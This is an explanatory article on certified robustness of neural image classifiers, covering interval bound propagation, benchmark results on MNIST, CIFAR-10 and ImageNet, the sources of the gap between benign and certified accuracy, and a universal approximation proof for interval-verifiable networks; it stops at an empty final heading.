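# Why robust training generalises, and whether certified accuracy can approach benign accuracy

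## What is the question, and which terms does it use?

A neural-network classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. A network that labels ordinary photographs well can still fail on a photograph that someone has changed too slightly to notice. Researchers call the changed photograph an adversarial example and the change an adversarial perturbation. They have developed ways to train networks to keep their predictions under small perturbations. They have also developed programs, called verifiers, that can sometimes prove that a network's prediction for a given input stays the same under such perturbations.

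The robustness gained in training partly carries over to photographs outside the training set, and no full theory explains why. Verifiers can prove robustness for far fewer test images than ordinary networks classify correctly, except on easy datasets such as the handwritten digits of MNIST. In their survey *SoK* (2020, final version 2023), Li, Xie and Li suggested that, with the right training, the share of inputs with a proof could equal the share that a network classifies correctly. Their argument combines results about what networks can represent with results about what training can find, and it relies on an assumption about unseen data that nobody has yet justified.

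### The worst-case loss

Suppose x is an input and y is its correct label. The adversary may replace x with any x′ within a distance ε of it, called the perturbation radius. Work on certified training mostly uses the ℓ∞ norm, which measures the largest change to any single coordinate, so the allowed inputs fill a box centred on x. Image researchers usually scale pixel values to between 0 and 1, so a radius of 8/255 lets every colour value of every pixel change by up to 8 of its 255 steps. Li and colleagues also assume the adversary has full knowledge of the network's architecture and parameters. A classifier is robust at x if it outputs y for every x′ in the box, including x itself.

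Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that give a low average loss L, a number that is large when the network's output fits the label badly. Robust training replaces the loss at x with the largest loss anywhere in the box:

> minimise over θ: E [ max over x′ in the box around x of L(f(x′; θ), y) ]

Here f is the network, and the expectation E is over pairs (x, y) drawn from the data distribution. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, credit this min-max objective to Madry and colleagues (2018). The distribution is unknown, so training minimises the average worst-case loss over a finite set of examples. Training can therefore directly achieve only a low worst-case loss on those examples, which does not guarantee a low loss on new data.

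The inner maximum is hard to compute exactly. For networks built from ReLUs (units that output max(z, 0)), deciding whether any x′ in the box changes the prediction is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly in every case. Training methods use an estimate of the maximum instead.

Adversarial training estimates the maximum loss in the box from below. An attack, typically projected gradient descent (PGD), starts at a point in the box and repeatedly takes a small step in a direction that raises the loss, projecting the point back into the box if it has left. The network then trains on the final point. Because this point lies in the box, its loss cannot exceed the maximum, but it may be much lower.

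Certified training takes its estimate from a verifier. The network gives each class a score, and it predicts y throughout the box if the score of y stays above the score of every other class. The difference between two such scores is a margin. A verifier computes a lower bound on each margin over the whole box; training feeds these pessimistic margins into the loss, and the result, the verified loss, is at least as large as the true maximum. So

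> adversarial loss ≤ worst-case loss ≤ verified loss.

Several recent methods minimise a loss that may lie above or below the true worst-case loss, instead of a strict upper bound on it. MTL-IBP minimises α times the verified loss plus (1 − α) times the adversarial loss, for some α between 0 and 1. SABR runs an attack and then bounds the network only over a smaller box around the point the attack found. These methods still count as certified training because their losses use a verifier's bounds, and a verifier run after training supplies the proofs.

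"Robust training" usually refers to both adversarial and certified training, but in their survey Li and colleagues use the term only for certified training and list adversarial training among the "empirical defenses".

### What attacks and verifiers establish

An attack that finds an adversarial example proves that the model is not robust on that input. If the attack finds none, the model may still not be robust, because the attack may simply be too weak, as Li (2023) observes in *Certifiably Trustworthy Deep Learning Systems at Scale*. An incomplete verifier, by contrast, gives valid proofs but may fail to prove robustness that holds. A complete verifier, given enough time, either proves robustness or returns a counterexample.

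The leading complete verifiers use branch and bound. A ReLU is stable if its input keeps one sign over the whole box, in which case it acts as a linear function, either zero or the identity. Otherwise it is unstable. The verifier starts with quickly computed lower and upper bounds on the smallest margin in the box. A positive lower bound proves robustness, and an upper bound at or below zero disproves it. If neither holds, the verifier picks an unstable ReLU, splits the problem by whether its input is negative, and bounds each case again. Once no unstable ReLUs remain, the network is linear within each case and linear programming gives the exact minimum.

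Every split can double the number of cases, so researchers set a time limit. Kaulen and colleagues allowed 1,000 seconds per input. An input that isn't resolved within the limit counts as unproved, so in practice a complete verifier's score is still only a lower bound.

Four accuracies follow from all this. Benign accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the network classifies correctly; papers also call it clean, natural or standard accuracy. True robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Empirical robust accuracy is the share that survives a given set of attacks, and certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier proves a correct and unchanging prediction. On the same network and the same inputs they always stand in this order:

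> certified ≤ true robust ≤ empirical robust ≤ benign

A benchmark by Li and colleagues shows how wide the gaps between them can be. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and evaluated them at ε = 8/255 on 100 test images, with a limit of 60 seconds per image. Their certified training method was CROWN-IBP, which combines interval bounds with tighter linear bounds.

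| Network | Training | Benign | Survives PGD | Proved by best complete verifier | Proved by intervals alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 neurons | adversarial | 33% | 22% | 19% | 0% |
| 50 neurons | certified | 31% | 28% | 27% | 27% |
| about 200,000 neurons | adversarial | 66% | 41% | 0% | 0% |
| about 200,000 neurons | certified | 46% | 31% | 0% | 28% |

The small adversarially trained network has a true robust accuracy between 19% and 22% on these images, but interval analysis of the same network yields 0%, a correct but useless lower bound. The true robust accuracy of the large adversarially trained network is only known to lie between 0% and 41%. Certified training of the same architecture narrows this range to between 28% and 31%, but lowers benign accuracy by 20 points. Certified accuracy therefore depends on both the network and the verifier, and a low value may be due to either.

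### Interval bound propagation on a small network

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the simplest incomplete verifier, and according to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) it is at the core of all recent state-of-the-art certified training methods. It carries a lower bound l and an upper bound u for each neuron through the network, layer by layer. For a layer that computes Wx + b, *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) gives the rule in this form:

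> new lower bound = W⁺l + W⁻u + b
> new upper bound = W⁺u + W⁻l + b

W⁺ is W with its negative entries set to zero, and W⁻ is W with its positive entries set to zero. An output is smallest when the inputs with positive weights are at their lower ends and the inputs with negative weights are at their upper ends, so the lower bound multiplies W⁺ by the lower ends and W⁻ by the upper ends. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to both ends of an interval gives the ends of the output interval. The whole computation takes about as much work as running the network a few times.

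A network with two inputs and two ReLUs is enough to show where the method goes wrong. Let

> f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

and let the prediction be the positive class whenever f is above 0. At the input (1, 0.5) the value is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, so the prediction is positive. With ε = 0.3, x₁ ranges over [0.7, 1.3] and x₂ over [0.2, 0.8].

| Quantity | IBP interval | True range |
|---|---|---|
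| x₁ + x₂ | [0.9, 2.1] | [0.9, 2.1] |
| x₁ − x₂ | [−0.1, 1.1] | [−0.1, 1.1] |
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | [0.9, 2.1] | [0.9, 2.1] |
| ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | [0, 1.1] | [0, 1.1] |
| f | [−0.2, 2.1] | [0.4, 1.6] |

Splitting the box, as branch and bound would, gives the true minimum. Where x₁ is at least x₂, both ReLUs pass their inputs through, and f = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is at least 0.4. Where x₁ is smaller than x₂, the ReLU of x₁ − x₂ outputs 0, and f = x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.9. The minimum is 0.4, so the network is robust at this input. IBP gives a lower bound of 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2, so it cannot prove this robustness.

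Every interval in the table is exact until the last row. The error comes from the subtraction, where IBP combines the smallest value of x₁ + x₂, which needs x₁ = 0.7, with the largest value of x₁ − x₂, which needs x₁ = 1.3, although no single input has both. Intervals don't record that two neurons depend on the same coordinate, and in a deep network these errors build up from layer to layer.

Tighter convex relaxations keep some of that information. The usual linear relaxation bounds an unstable ReLU from above by a straight line through the two ends of its range, in this case (11/12)(x₁ − x₂ + 0.1). Substituting this line for ReLU(x₁ − x₂) gives f a lower bound of x₁/12 + 23x₂/12 − 11/120, whose minimum over the box is 0.35. This verifier therefore proves that f is above 0 throughout the box, which IBP could not. *Position* (2025), a paper on what certificates mean for security, describes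 a trade-off in which IBP is more general but convex relaxation typically gives tighter bounds.

The radius ε matters too. For ε up to 0.5, IBP's lower bound for this network is 1 − 4ε, while the true minimum is 1 − 2ε. IBP can therefore certify only radii below 0.25, although the network is robust at every radius below 0.5.

The network 2·ReLU(x₂) gives the same output as f wherever x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ 0. On the same box with ε = 0.3, IBP gives exactly [0.4, 1.6], and the proof succeeds. Whether intervals suffice therefore depends on both the function and how the weights compute it. Certified training exploits this because it can move the weights towards networks on which the bounds are tight. On the small certified network in the benchmark, for example, IBP proved as many images robust as the complete verifiers did.

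### One certificate and many unseen inputs

A certificate is a theorem that a particular network gives the same label to every point in a box, meaning every point within ε of a particular input. Rounding errors aside, it holds whatever data the network was trained on. Li and colleagues report that floating-point arithmetic has made some complete verifiers unsound. The certificate doesn't cover points outside the box. A new photograph of a cat will normally differ from every cat in the training set by far more than 8/255 in some pixel, so even certificates for every training image would not cover it.

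Certified accuracy on unseen data is the probability that the verifier finds a proof for an input drawn at random from the data distribution. A test set estimates that probability much as an opinion poll estimates a vote. If a network's makers fixed it before looking at the test set, and the n test inputs are independent, Hoeffding's inequality says that the probability of the measured share being off by t or more is at most 2·exp(−2nt²). Setting this bound to 5% gives t = √(ln 40 / (2n)). With 10,000 test inputs, the margin is about 1.4 percentage points. With the 100 images of the benchmark above, it is nearly 14 points, so the benchmark's percentages describe those 100 images but only roughly estimate certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 as a whole.

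The proviso about the test set matters because it often fails in certified training. Kaulen and colleagues describe choosing hyperparameters on the test set as seemingly common practice. They searched twice for the best trade-offs between benign and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, once using the test set and once using a held-out fifth of the training set. The trade-offs from the held-out search were worse in every case. Some of the difference might come from setting training images aside, but its direction is what one would expect if tuning on the test set inflated the results. A wider margin of error can account for part of this problem. If someone picks the best of 300 networks, all fixed in advance, a margin that holds for all of them at once is about 2.2 percentage points on 10,000 inputs. That margin does not cover an automated search that uses earlier test scores to choose each configuration,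 because the networks are then not fixed in advance.

A clean test set makes it easy to measure how well certified robustness generalises, but explaining the result is an open problem. Hoeffding's inequality assumes nothing about the network or its training, so it applies equally to a network with proofs for half of all unseen inputs and to one that has memorised its training set and has proofs for none. It therefore can't explain the difference between them. The robust generalisation gap is robust accuracy on the training set minus robust accuracy on unseen data. A theory of this gap would predict its size from the data, the architecture and the training method, and explain why it is not larger.

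### The argument that certified accuracy could catch up

The suggestion appears in the survey's list of future directions, under the heading "Effective robust training with theoretical understanding". Li and colleagues begin by contrasting training with verification, which has proven limits. Complete verification is NP-complete, and unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee even a constant fraction of the radius that a complete one would certify. Li and colleagues know of no comparable limit on training.

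1. Networks that interval analysis can verify are universal approximators, so the looseness of intervals does not by itself restrict what such networks can represent.
2. Training with interval bounds converges, under some assumptions.
3. If such training is effective and also generalises, certified accuracy could be on par with benign accuracy.

The conclusion is conditional, and the survey acknowledges in its next sentence that a theoretical understanding of "why robust training generalizes" is still lacking. Li repeated the passage almost word for word in his 2023 dissertation, with "certified training" in the heading.

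The argument could also fail at points other than generalisation. The approximation result shows that suitable networks exist, while the convergence result concerns the networks that training reaches. Together they support one conclusion only if they apply to the same networks, or at least to networks of comparable size and kind. Training may also have a limit that is not yet known.

Whether certified accuracy can approach benign accuracy also depends on which benign accuracy is meant. A network that gives every CIFAR-10 image the same label has a benign accuracy of 10%, and its certified accuracy is also 10% because no perturbation changes its output. Since even a network this inaccurate can match its own benign accuracy, the claim is interesting only if the comparison is with the accuracy that ordinary training reaches on the same data. The claim then assumes that the data permit a classifier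 that is both that accurate and robust at the chosen radius, a premise the survey's steps leave out. This premise does not always hold. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.5, for example, an adversary can turn any image into the same uniform grey, as Li and colleagues note about MNIST, and no training method can recover a label from that.

The survey cites one positive result on generalisation: robust learning that generalises is achievable when an efficient complete verifier exists. IBP is efficient but incomplete, so the result does not cover the interval training of the first two steps. Li and colleagues leave the extension to incomplete verifiers as future work.

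## How far is certified accuracy from benign accuracy today?

On MNIST, certified accuracy at a small radius is within one percentage point of the benign accuracy that ordinary training reaches. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, networks trained with interval bounds reach about 35% certified accuracy, while the same architecture with ordinary training reaches 91% benign accuracy. Results for other norms and other kinds of certificate are hard to compare with these, because a proof at one radius in one norm may cover far more perturbations than a proof at a different radius or in a different norm.

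### Interval training and the ℓ∞ norm

Two recent studies compare certified training methods under equal conditions. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) reimplemented six methods in one code library and tuned each one. They also corrected how earlier code handled batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values using statistics from the current batch of images. Kaulen and colleagues then searched more widely over the settings of four of the six methods. Both teams trained CNN7, the standard convolutional network in this field, and then ran a complete verifier for up to 1,000 seconds per image.

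The table below gives the highest certified accuracy in either study's tables for each setting, along with the same network's benign accuracy. TinyImageNet is a dataset of small colour photographs in 200 classes. All the certificates are deterministic, meaning that a sound verifier's proof holds with certainty.

| Dataset | ℓ∞ radius | Benign, ordinary training | Benign, certified training | Certified |
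|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.50% | 99.16% | 98.52% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.50% | 98.52% | 94.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 91.27% | 79.87% | 64.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 91.27% | 54.28% | 35.41% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 47.96% | 39.75% | 30.67% |

The certified networks for MNIST at 0.1 and CIFAR-10 at 8/255 come from Mao and colleagues, and the other three from Kaulen and colleagues. The figures are probably a little too high, since both teams chose settings using the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained their networks with three random seeds, the standard deviation reached 0.5 points, so smaller differences between methods mean little.

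Progress at 8/255 has been slow. Gowal and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, certified 32.04% of CIFAR-10 images with a benign accuracy of 49.49%. Seven years later, the network in the table is 3.4 points better on certified accuracy and 4.8 points better on benign accuracy. The leaderboard in the survey by Li and colleagues, which runs to August 2022, lists a higher certified accuracy of 40.06% at this radius, achieved by ℓ∞-distance nets, whose neurons compute distances instead of weighted sums. Neither of the two recent studies included such networks, so 35% is roughly where interval training of conventional networks stands, not deterministic certification as a whole.

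### Lipschitz-constrained networks and the ℓ2 norm

Other deterministic certificates rest on a network's Lipschitz constant L, which limits how much its scores can change per unit of change in the input. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the rule for the ℓ2 norm, which measures the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation:

> certified radius = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L)

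If every layer has a Lipschitz constant L of at most 1, a margin of 0.2 between the two highest scores certifies a radius of about 0.14, or 36/255. Computing this certificate takes a single run of the network. A large margin alone does not guarantee robustness. Brau and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image on which an ordinary network has a margin of 10.2, but the margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. On the same image, a Lipschitz-constrained network has a certified radius of about 0.24.

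In 2025 Mao and colleagues wrote that no scalable deterministic training method existed for norms other than ℓ∞. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson have since trained Lipschitz-constrained networks with up to two billion parameters (*LipNeXt*, 2026).

| Dataset | ℓ2 radius | Benign | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| TinyImageNet | 36/255 | 45.5% | 35.0% |
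| ImageNet | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The CIFAR-10 network's training data included generated images. A smaller version trained without them reached 85.0% benign accuracy and 73.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. On ImageNet, a collection of full-size photographs in 1,000 classes, Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for each radius. Increasing the network size from one to two billion parameters raised certified accuracy by 0.9 percentage points at the smaller radius and 1.3 at the larger.

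When every colour value changes at once, these radii allow no larger a change per value than the ℓ∞ radii above, despite the bigger numbers. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so changing each by ε gives a perturbation of ℓ2 length √3072 · ε, or about 55ε. A certificate at ℓ2 radius 36/255 therefore covers a change to all values of only up to 0.65/255 each. At 108/255 it covers 1.95/255 each, which is close enough to the ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 to compare the results roughly. There, the Lipschitz-constrained network has higher benign accuracy than the interval-trained network (92.7% against 79.9%) but lower certified accuracy (55.8% against 64.5%). It is also much larger and was trained on more data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method.

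Software errors can invalidate deterministic certificates too. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues formally checked the reference code for GloRo, an earlier Lipschitz method, and found exploitable flaws. In one demonstration, the code marked 98.42% of MNIST test images as certified at a radius of 1.58, even though the model had many adversarial examples within that radius. Brau and colleagues add that LipNeXt relies on low-precision arithmetic, so whether its Lipschitz constant is valid depends on rounding throughout the pipeline.

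### Probabilistic certificates

Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most frequent class. Suppose that, under Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the network outputs its top class with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B. The majority vote then cannot change within an ℓ2 radius of

> (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.64. The two probabilities have to be estimated from samples, so the certificate can be wrong, with a small probability that the user fixes in advance. It also applies only to the smoothed classifier, which needs many runs of the network for every prediction.

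*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) uses a diffusion model to remove the noise before classification. It reports 92.0% certified accuracy on MNIST at an ℓ2 radius of 1.25, up from 89.8% for the best earlier method. Spread evenly over the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, that radius allows a change of only 0.045 per pixel, so this result is weaker than the 94.0% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3.

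Smoothing is attractive on ImageNet because it works with almost any existing classifier. The experiments in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) start from a network with 88.6% benign accuracy, far above LipNeXt's 57.0%, although the noise lowers the smoothed classifier's accuracy somewhat. They attempt certification on only 250 images, which leaves a margin of error of nearly 9 percentage points.

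*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports the highest recent figures for CIFAR-10, using the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the changes to all colour values. Certified accuracy is 86.1% at radius 0.5 and 81.0% at radius 3, while the best earlier method in the comparison achieves 69.8% and 29.2%. The new method replaces much of the sampling with a calculation on a linear approximation to the network near the input. This calculation yields a valid certificate only if it also bounds the approximation error. Without that bound, the percentages would be estimates of robustness and could exceed the true value, so they should not count as the state of the art until someone has checked that the method bounds the error.

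### Three parts of the gap

For a given architecture, the distance between the benign accuracy of ordinary training and the certified accuracy of a robustly trained network is the sum of three differences:

> (ordinary benign − benign) + (benign − true robust) + (true robust − certified)

The gap between the benign accuracy of a normally trained network and the certified accuracy of a robustly trained one has three parts. The first is the benign accuracy lost through robust training. The second is the share of inputs that the robustly trained network classifies correctly but not robustly. The third is the share that it classifies correctly and robustly, but for which the verifier finds no proof. The true robust accuracy is unknown, but it lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack.

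On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Mao and colleagues report a benign accuracy of 91.27% for CNN7 with ordinary training. With MTL-IBP training, benign accuracy is 78.82%, accuracy under attack is 67.69% and certified accuracy is 64.41%. The gap between ordinary benign accuracy and certified accuracy is therefore 26.86 points. The lower benign accuracy under robust training accounts for 91.27 − 78.82 = 12.45 of these points. Images that are classified correctly until attacked account for another 78.82 − 67.69 = 11.13 points, and these are certainly not robust. The remaining 3.28 points are images on which neither the attack nor the verifier succeeded. Depending on how many of these images are robust, non-robust images account for 11.13 to 14.41 points of the gap, and robust images without a proof account for the other 3.28 to zero.

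The same arithmetic on other networks in the benchmark gives the following, in percentage points:

| Training | Setting | Benign accuracy given up | Correct but not robust | Robust but unproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 12.45 | 11.13 to 14.41 | 0 to 3.28 |
| MTL-IBP | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 36.99 | 18.26 to 18.87 | 0 to 0.61 |
| MTL-IBP | TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 11.99 | 7.48 to 8.24 | 0 to 0.76 |
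| TAPS | MNIST, 0.3 | 0.94 | 3.90 to 4.61 | 0 to 0.71 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 2.60 | 16.26 to 88.67 | 0 to 72.41 |

TAPS is a certified training method that uses intervals for the first layers and an attack for the rest. The first column is a net figure because a robustly trained network may get some images right that an ordinary network gets wrong.

Even a perfect verifier would add at most 3.28 points to the certified accuracy of the MTL-IBP network at 2/255, and at most 0.61 at 8/255, so almost all of the gap comes from the networks themselves. For the adversarially trained network, most of the gap comes from the verifier. This network keeps nearly all its benign accuracy, and 72.41% of images survive attack, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within the time limit, so its certified accuracy is close to zero. Certified training therefore nearly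 removes the third part of the gap but enlarges the rest, mainly the first part.

The loss in accuracy is especially large at 8/255. The best adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10, trained on 300 million generated images, reaches 74% accuracy under attack, according to Brau and colleagues, while the MTL-IBP network reaches 36%. The first network's true robust accuracy could be lower than 74%, and nobody can yet prove by how much.

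Different certified training methods also fail on largely the same images. On MNIST at radius 0.3, Mao and colleagues found that none of their six networks had a certificate for 452 of the 10,000 test images. If the networks failed independently, the expected number would be almost zero. The best of the six lacks a certificate for about 605 images, so about three quarters of its failures are shared by all the others. Mao and colleagues suggest that some inputs are intrinsically harder, and they support this by finding the same pattern with other architectures, verifiers and datasets. But all their methods rely on interval bounds, so a shared weakness of those bounds could also produce the pattern.

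### Searching the whole trade-off

The gap between benign and certified accuracy depends on the network chosen, because every certified training method has settings that trade benign accuracy for certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, De Palma and colleagues, who proposed MTL-IBP, reported 80.11% benign and 63.24% certified accuracy. Mao and colleagues reported 78.82% and 64.41% for the same method. Neither result is better on both measures, so MTL-IBP's rank in a table with one row per method would depend on which result the table included.

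Kaulen and colleagues therefore looked for each method's Pareto front, the set of configurations where neither accuracy can be raised without lowering the other. They varied all the settings together, including the learning rate, the length of the phase in which ε grows, the radius used in training and the weight of the verified loss. After each trial, a statistical model predicted both accuracies for untried configurations, with an uncertainty for each prediction, and the search then tried the configuration with the largest expected improvement to the front. The search ran for 100 trials from each of three random seeds. To exclude extreme trade-offs, it required minimum accuracies, which at 2/255 were 60% benign and 40% certified.

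A complete verifier would have been too slow for 300 networks per method and setting, so the search used fast incomplete verifiers. The complete verifier ran only on networks from the final front, with one representative for each group of near-identical results. Among the MTL-IBP networks on the 2/255 front, the rank correlation between the fast and the complete verifier's results was only 0.33, so the search may have missed better networks. At 8/255 the correlation was close to 1. On CIFAR-10, cutting the verification time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image left the fronts unchanged.

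Much of the apparent progress since the first interval methods came from poor tuning of the older methods. In the results of Mao and colleagues at 2/255, MTL-IBP beats the 2020 method CROWN-IBP by 11.2 points of benign accuracy and 7.3 points of certified accuracy. After a wider hyperparameter search by Kaulen and colleagues, a comparable pair of networks differs by about 3.5 points on each. Tuning may not explain all of the reduction, because Kaulen and colleagues also left out an approximation that Mao and colleagues had used to reduce CROWN-IBP's computation.

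At 8/255 all four methods contribute networks to the combined front, including plain IBP, which reaches 35.35% certified and 50.98% benign accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large radii has stalled, and they suspect a performance barrier for interval training on MNIST at 0.3. Mao and colleagues had already seen the lead of newer methods shrink in that MNIST setting. In the earlier literature, the best of these methods left 8% fewer images uncertified than IBP, but with equal tuning the difference was 2.5%.

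At small radii, however, the search showed that the newer methods could do better than their published results. On TinyImageNet, SABR's benign accuracy rose from 30.58% in the benchmark by Mao and colleagues to 42.10%, and its certified accuracy rose from 20.96% to 27.42%. Since changing only the settings produced gains this large, published certified accuracies are a poor guide to what a method can do.

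### Certified accuracy and deployed security

*Position* argues that even 100% certified accuracy would not make a deployed model secure. A certificate guarantees only that the prediction stays the same within a certain distance of the input the model received. It doesn't guarantee that the prediction is correct or that nobody has tampered with the input. An attacker can push a photograph so far past a decision boundary that the altered version receives a certificate for the wrong class. The paper therefore argues that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information a certification method currently gives the operator. It also warns that attackers can use published certificates to guide their search for adversarial inputs, and that talk of guarantees may lead users to neglect other protections.

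Certified accuracy counts only predictions that are both correct and certified not to change within a distance ε of the input. Testers can check which are correct because they know the labels. Suppose new inputs come from the same distribution as the test set, and an attacker changes each by at most ε in the certified norm. The correct, certified predictions stay correct, so the model's accuracy under attack is at least its certified accuracy, sampling error aside. The operator need not know which inputs the attacker has changed.

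Under the same assumption, an individual certificate can also rule out a successful attack. If the received input has a certificate of radius ε and the original lies within ε of it, the original is inside the certified region and gets the same prediction. An adversarial example can therefore be certified only if the attacker moved the input farther than the certified radius.

The answer fails for attackers who do not stay within the chosen norm and radius. Changing a single colour value by 9/255 falls outside an ℓ∞ certificate of 8/255, although the change's ℓ2 length is only a quarter of 36/255. Slightly rotating a photograph can change many pixels by much more. *Position* rejects the reply that a limited guarantee is still better than none, because users are likely to overestimate what the guarantee covers. The paper supports this prediction with a comparison to privacy technology rather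 than with evidence from users of certified models.

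## Can a network that interval analysis can verify also be accurate?

A network that interval analysis can verify can, in principle, also be accurate. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) proved in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* that every continuous function can be closely approximated by a ReLU network on which IBP is almost exact. Li and colleagues rely on results of this kind for the first step of their argument, that networks verifiable by intervals are universal approximators. The 2019 proof shows only that such a network exists. The network it constructs is far too large to build for images, and the proof does not establish whether training finds a smaller one.

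Let f be a continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and let δ be any number above 0. For a box B, write l and u for the smallest and largest values of f on B. Then there is a ReLU network n such that, for every box B in the set,

> [l + δ, u − δ] ⊆ IBP output of n on B ⊆ [l − δ, u + δ].

The right inclusion limits how loose IBP can be. The left inclusion ensures that n varies as much as f does, but imposes no constraint when u − l is below 2δ. The same network must satisfy both for boxes of every size and position. A single point is also a box, with l = u = f(x), so the theorem includes the classical universal approximation theorem, which guarantees a network within δ of f at every point but gives no guarantee about IBP.

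For a classifier, let f be a class's margin over the highest-scoring other class. Suppose a trained network is robust on the boxes around some of its test images. The correct class has a positive margin throughout each such box, and because the box is closed, that margin has a positive minimum. If γ is the smallest of these minima, every other class has a margin of at most −γ there. Applying the theorem to every class's margin with δ below γ gives a new network for which IBP bounds the correct class's output above 0 and the others below 0. IBP therefore certifies the new network on every test image where the old one was robust. If δ is also smaller than the predicted class's margin at every unperturbed test image, the predictions on those images don't change, so benign accuracy stays the same.

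The theorem removes one part of the gap between benign and certified accuracy, the images on which the network is robust but has not been proven robust. For the adversarially trained CNN7 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, that part could be as large as 72 percentage points. If the network is truly robust on most of the images that survive attack, there is another network with the same benign accuracy and a certified accuracy much higher than the 64.5% that the best certified training achieves. The theorem cannot help with images on which the original network is not robust, because the new network also approximates the original's mistakes.

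### One function, two networks

To show why the classical theorem is not enough, Baader and colleagues consider a function that equals 1 up to x = 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at x = 1, and stays there. They give two ReLU networks that compute it exactly. On the box [0, 1], IBP returns [0, 3/2] for one and [0, 1], the true range, for the other. The following weights produce these intervals:

> n₁(x) = ReLU(1 − 1.5·ReLU(x) + 0.5·ReLU(x))
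> n₂(x) = ReLU(1 − ReLU(x))

In n₁, two neurons both compute ReLU(x), and each ranges over [0, 1]. For the upper bound, IBP combines the value 0 of one neuron with the value 1 of the other, although the two are always equal, and gets 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. With δ = 1/4, the theorem allows an upper bound of at most 1.25, so n₂ qualifies but n₁ does not. The classical theorem does not distinguish between the two networks. A proof for IBP therefore has to construct weights that keep such overestimates small.

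### How the proof works

The construction cuts f into horizontal slices of height δ/2. Slice k is 0 where f lies below the slice, rises with f inside it, and stays at δ/2 where f lies above. Adding all the slices to the minimum of f gives f. For each slice, Baader and colleagues build a network whose output and IBP bounds lie between 0 and 1. After the network is multiplied by δ/2, its output and bounds can be off by at most the height of the slice.

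The slice networks consist of local bumps on a grid. Since f is continuous on a closed and bounded set, it is uniformly continuous, so the grid can be made fine enough that f changes by at most δ/2 from one grid line to the next. Each bump equals 1 on a hyperrectangle whose corners are grid points and falls to 0 before the neighbouring grid points. To compute a bump, the network uses two ramps per coordinate, one for each side of the hyperrectangle, clips every ramp at 1, takes the minimum over all of them and applies a ReLU.

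IBP is exact on a bump in two situations:

- If the input box lies inside the hyperrectangle, clipping turns every ramp into exactly 1. The intervals have no width left, so the minimum loses no precision and the output is exactly 1.
- If the input box lies entirely beyond the neighbouring grid points, at least one ramp is far below 0 on the whole box. The network computes the minimum of two numbers with four ReLUs. IBP's upper bound on this minimum may be too high, but it never exceeds the average of the two numbers' upper bounds. Steep ramps make up for this. With two inputs there are four ramps, which the network compares in two rounds. Each ramp drops to −7 at the next grid line, so the upper bound is at most (−7 + 1)/2 = −3 after one round and (−3 + 1)/2 = −1 after the other. The final ReLU turns this into exactly 0.

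On all other boxes, IBP returns some interval within [0, 1].

A slice network adds up the bumps for all hyperrectangles that tightly enclose a box on which f is at least δ/2 above the top of the slice, then clips the sum at 1. It needs bumps for hyperrectangles larger than one grid cell because, on a box that covers two cells, each cell's own bump ranges from near 0 to 1. With only those bumps, IBP would give the sum a lower bound near 0 even if f were high on the whole box. The bump for the larger hyperrectangle contributes exactly 1 on that box. The other bumps can only add to this, and clipping removes the excess. IBP therefore gives exactly 1 for a slice if f is at least δ/2 above the slice on the whole box, and exactly 0 if f is at least δ/2 below it.

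The remaining step is to count slices. Suppose f ranges from 0 to 1 and δ = 0.2, which gives ten slices of height 0.1. Take a box on which f varies between 0.43 and 0.58. The three slices up to 0.3 are exactly full, since f stays at least 0.1 above them, and the three slices from 0.7 upwards are exactly empty. The four slices in between contribute between 0 and 0.1 each, so the IBP output lies within [0.3, 0.7], which is inside the theorem's bound of [0.23, 0.78]. On a larger box, many more slices lie in the middle, but f crosses most of them completely, so the full range is correct for those slices. Only the slices near the minimum and maximum of f can lose precision, and the loss at each end is at most two slice heights, or δ.

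### How large the network is

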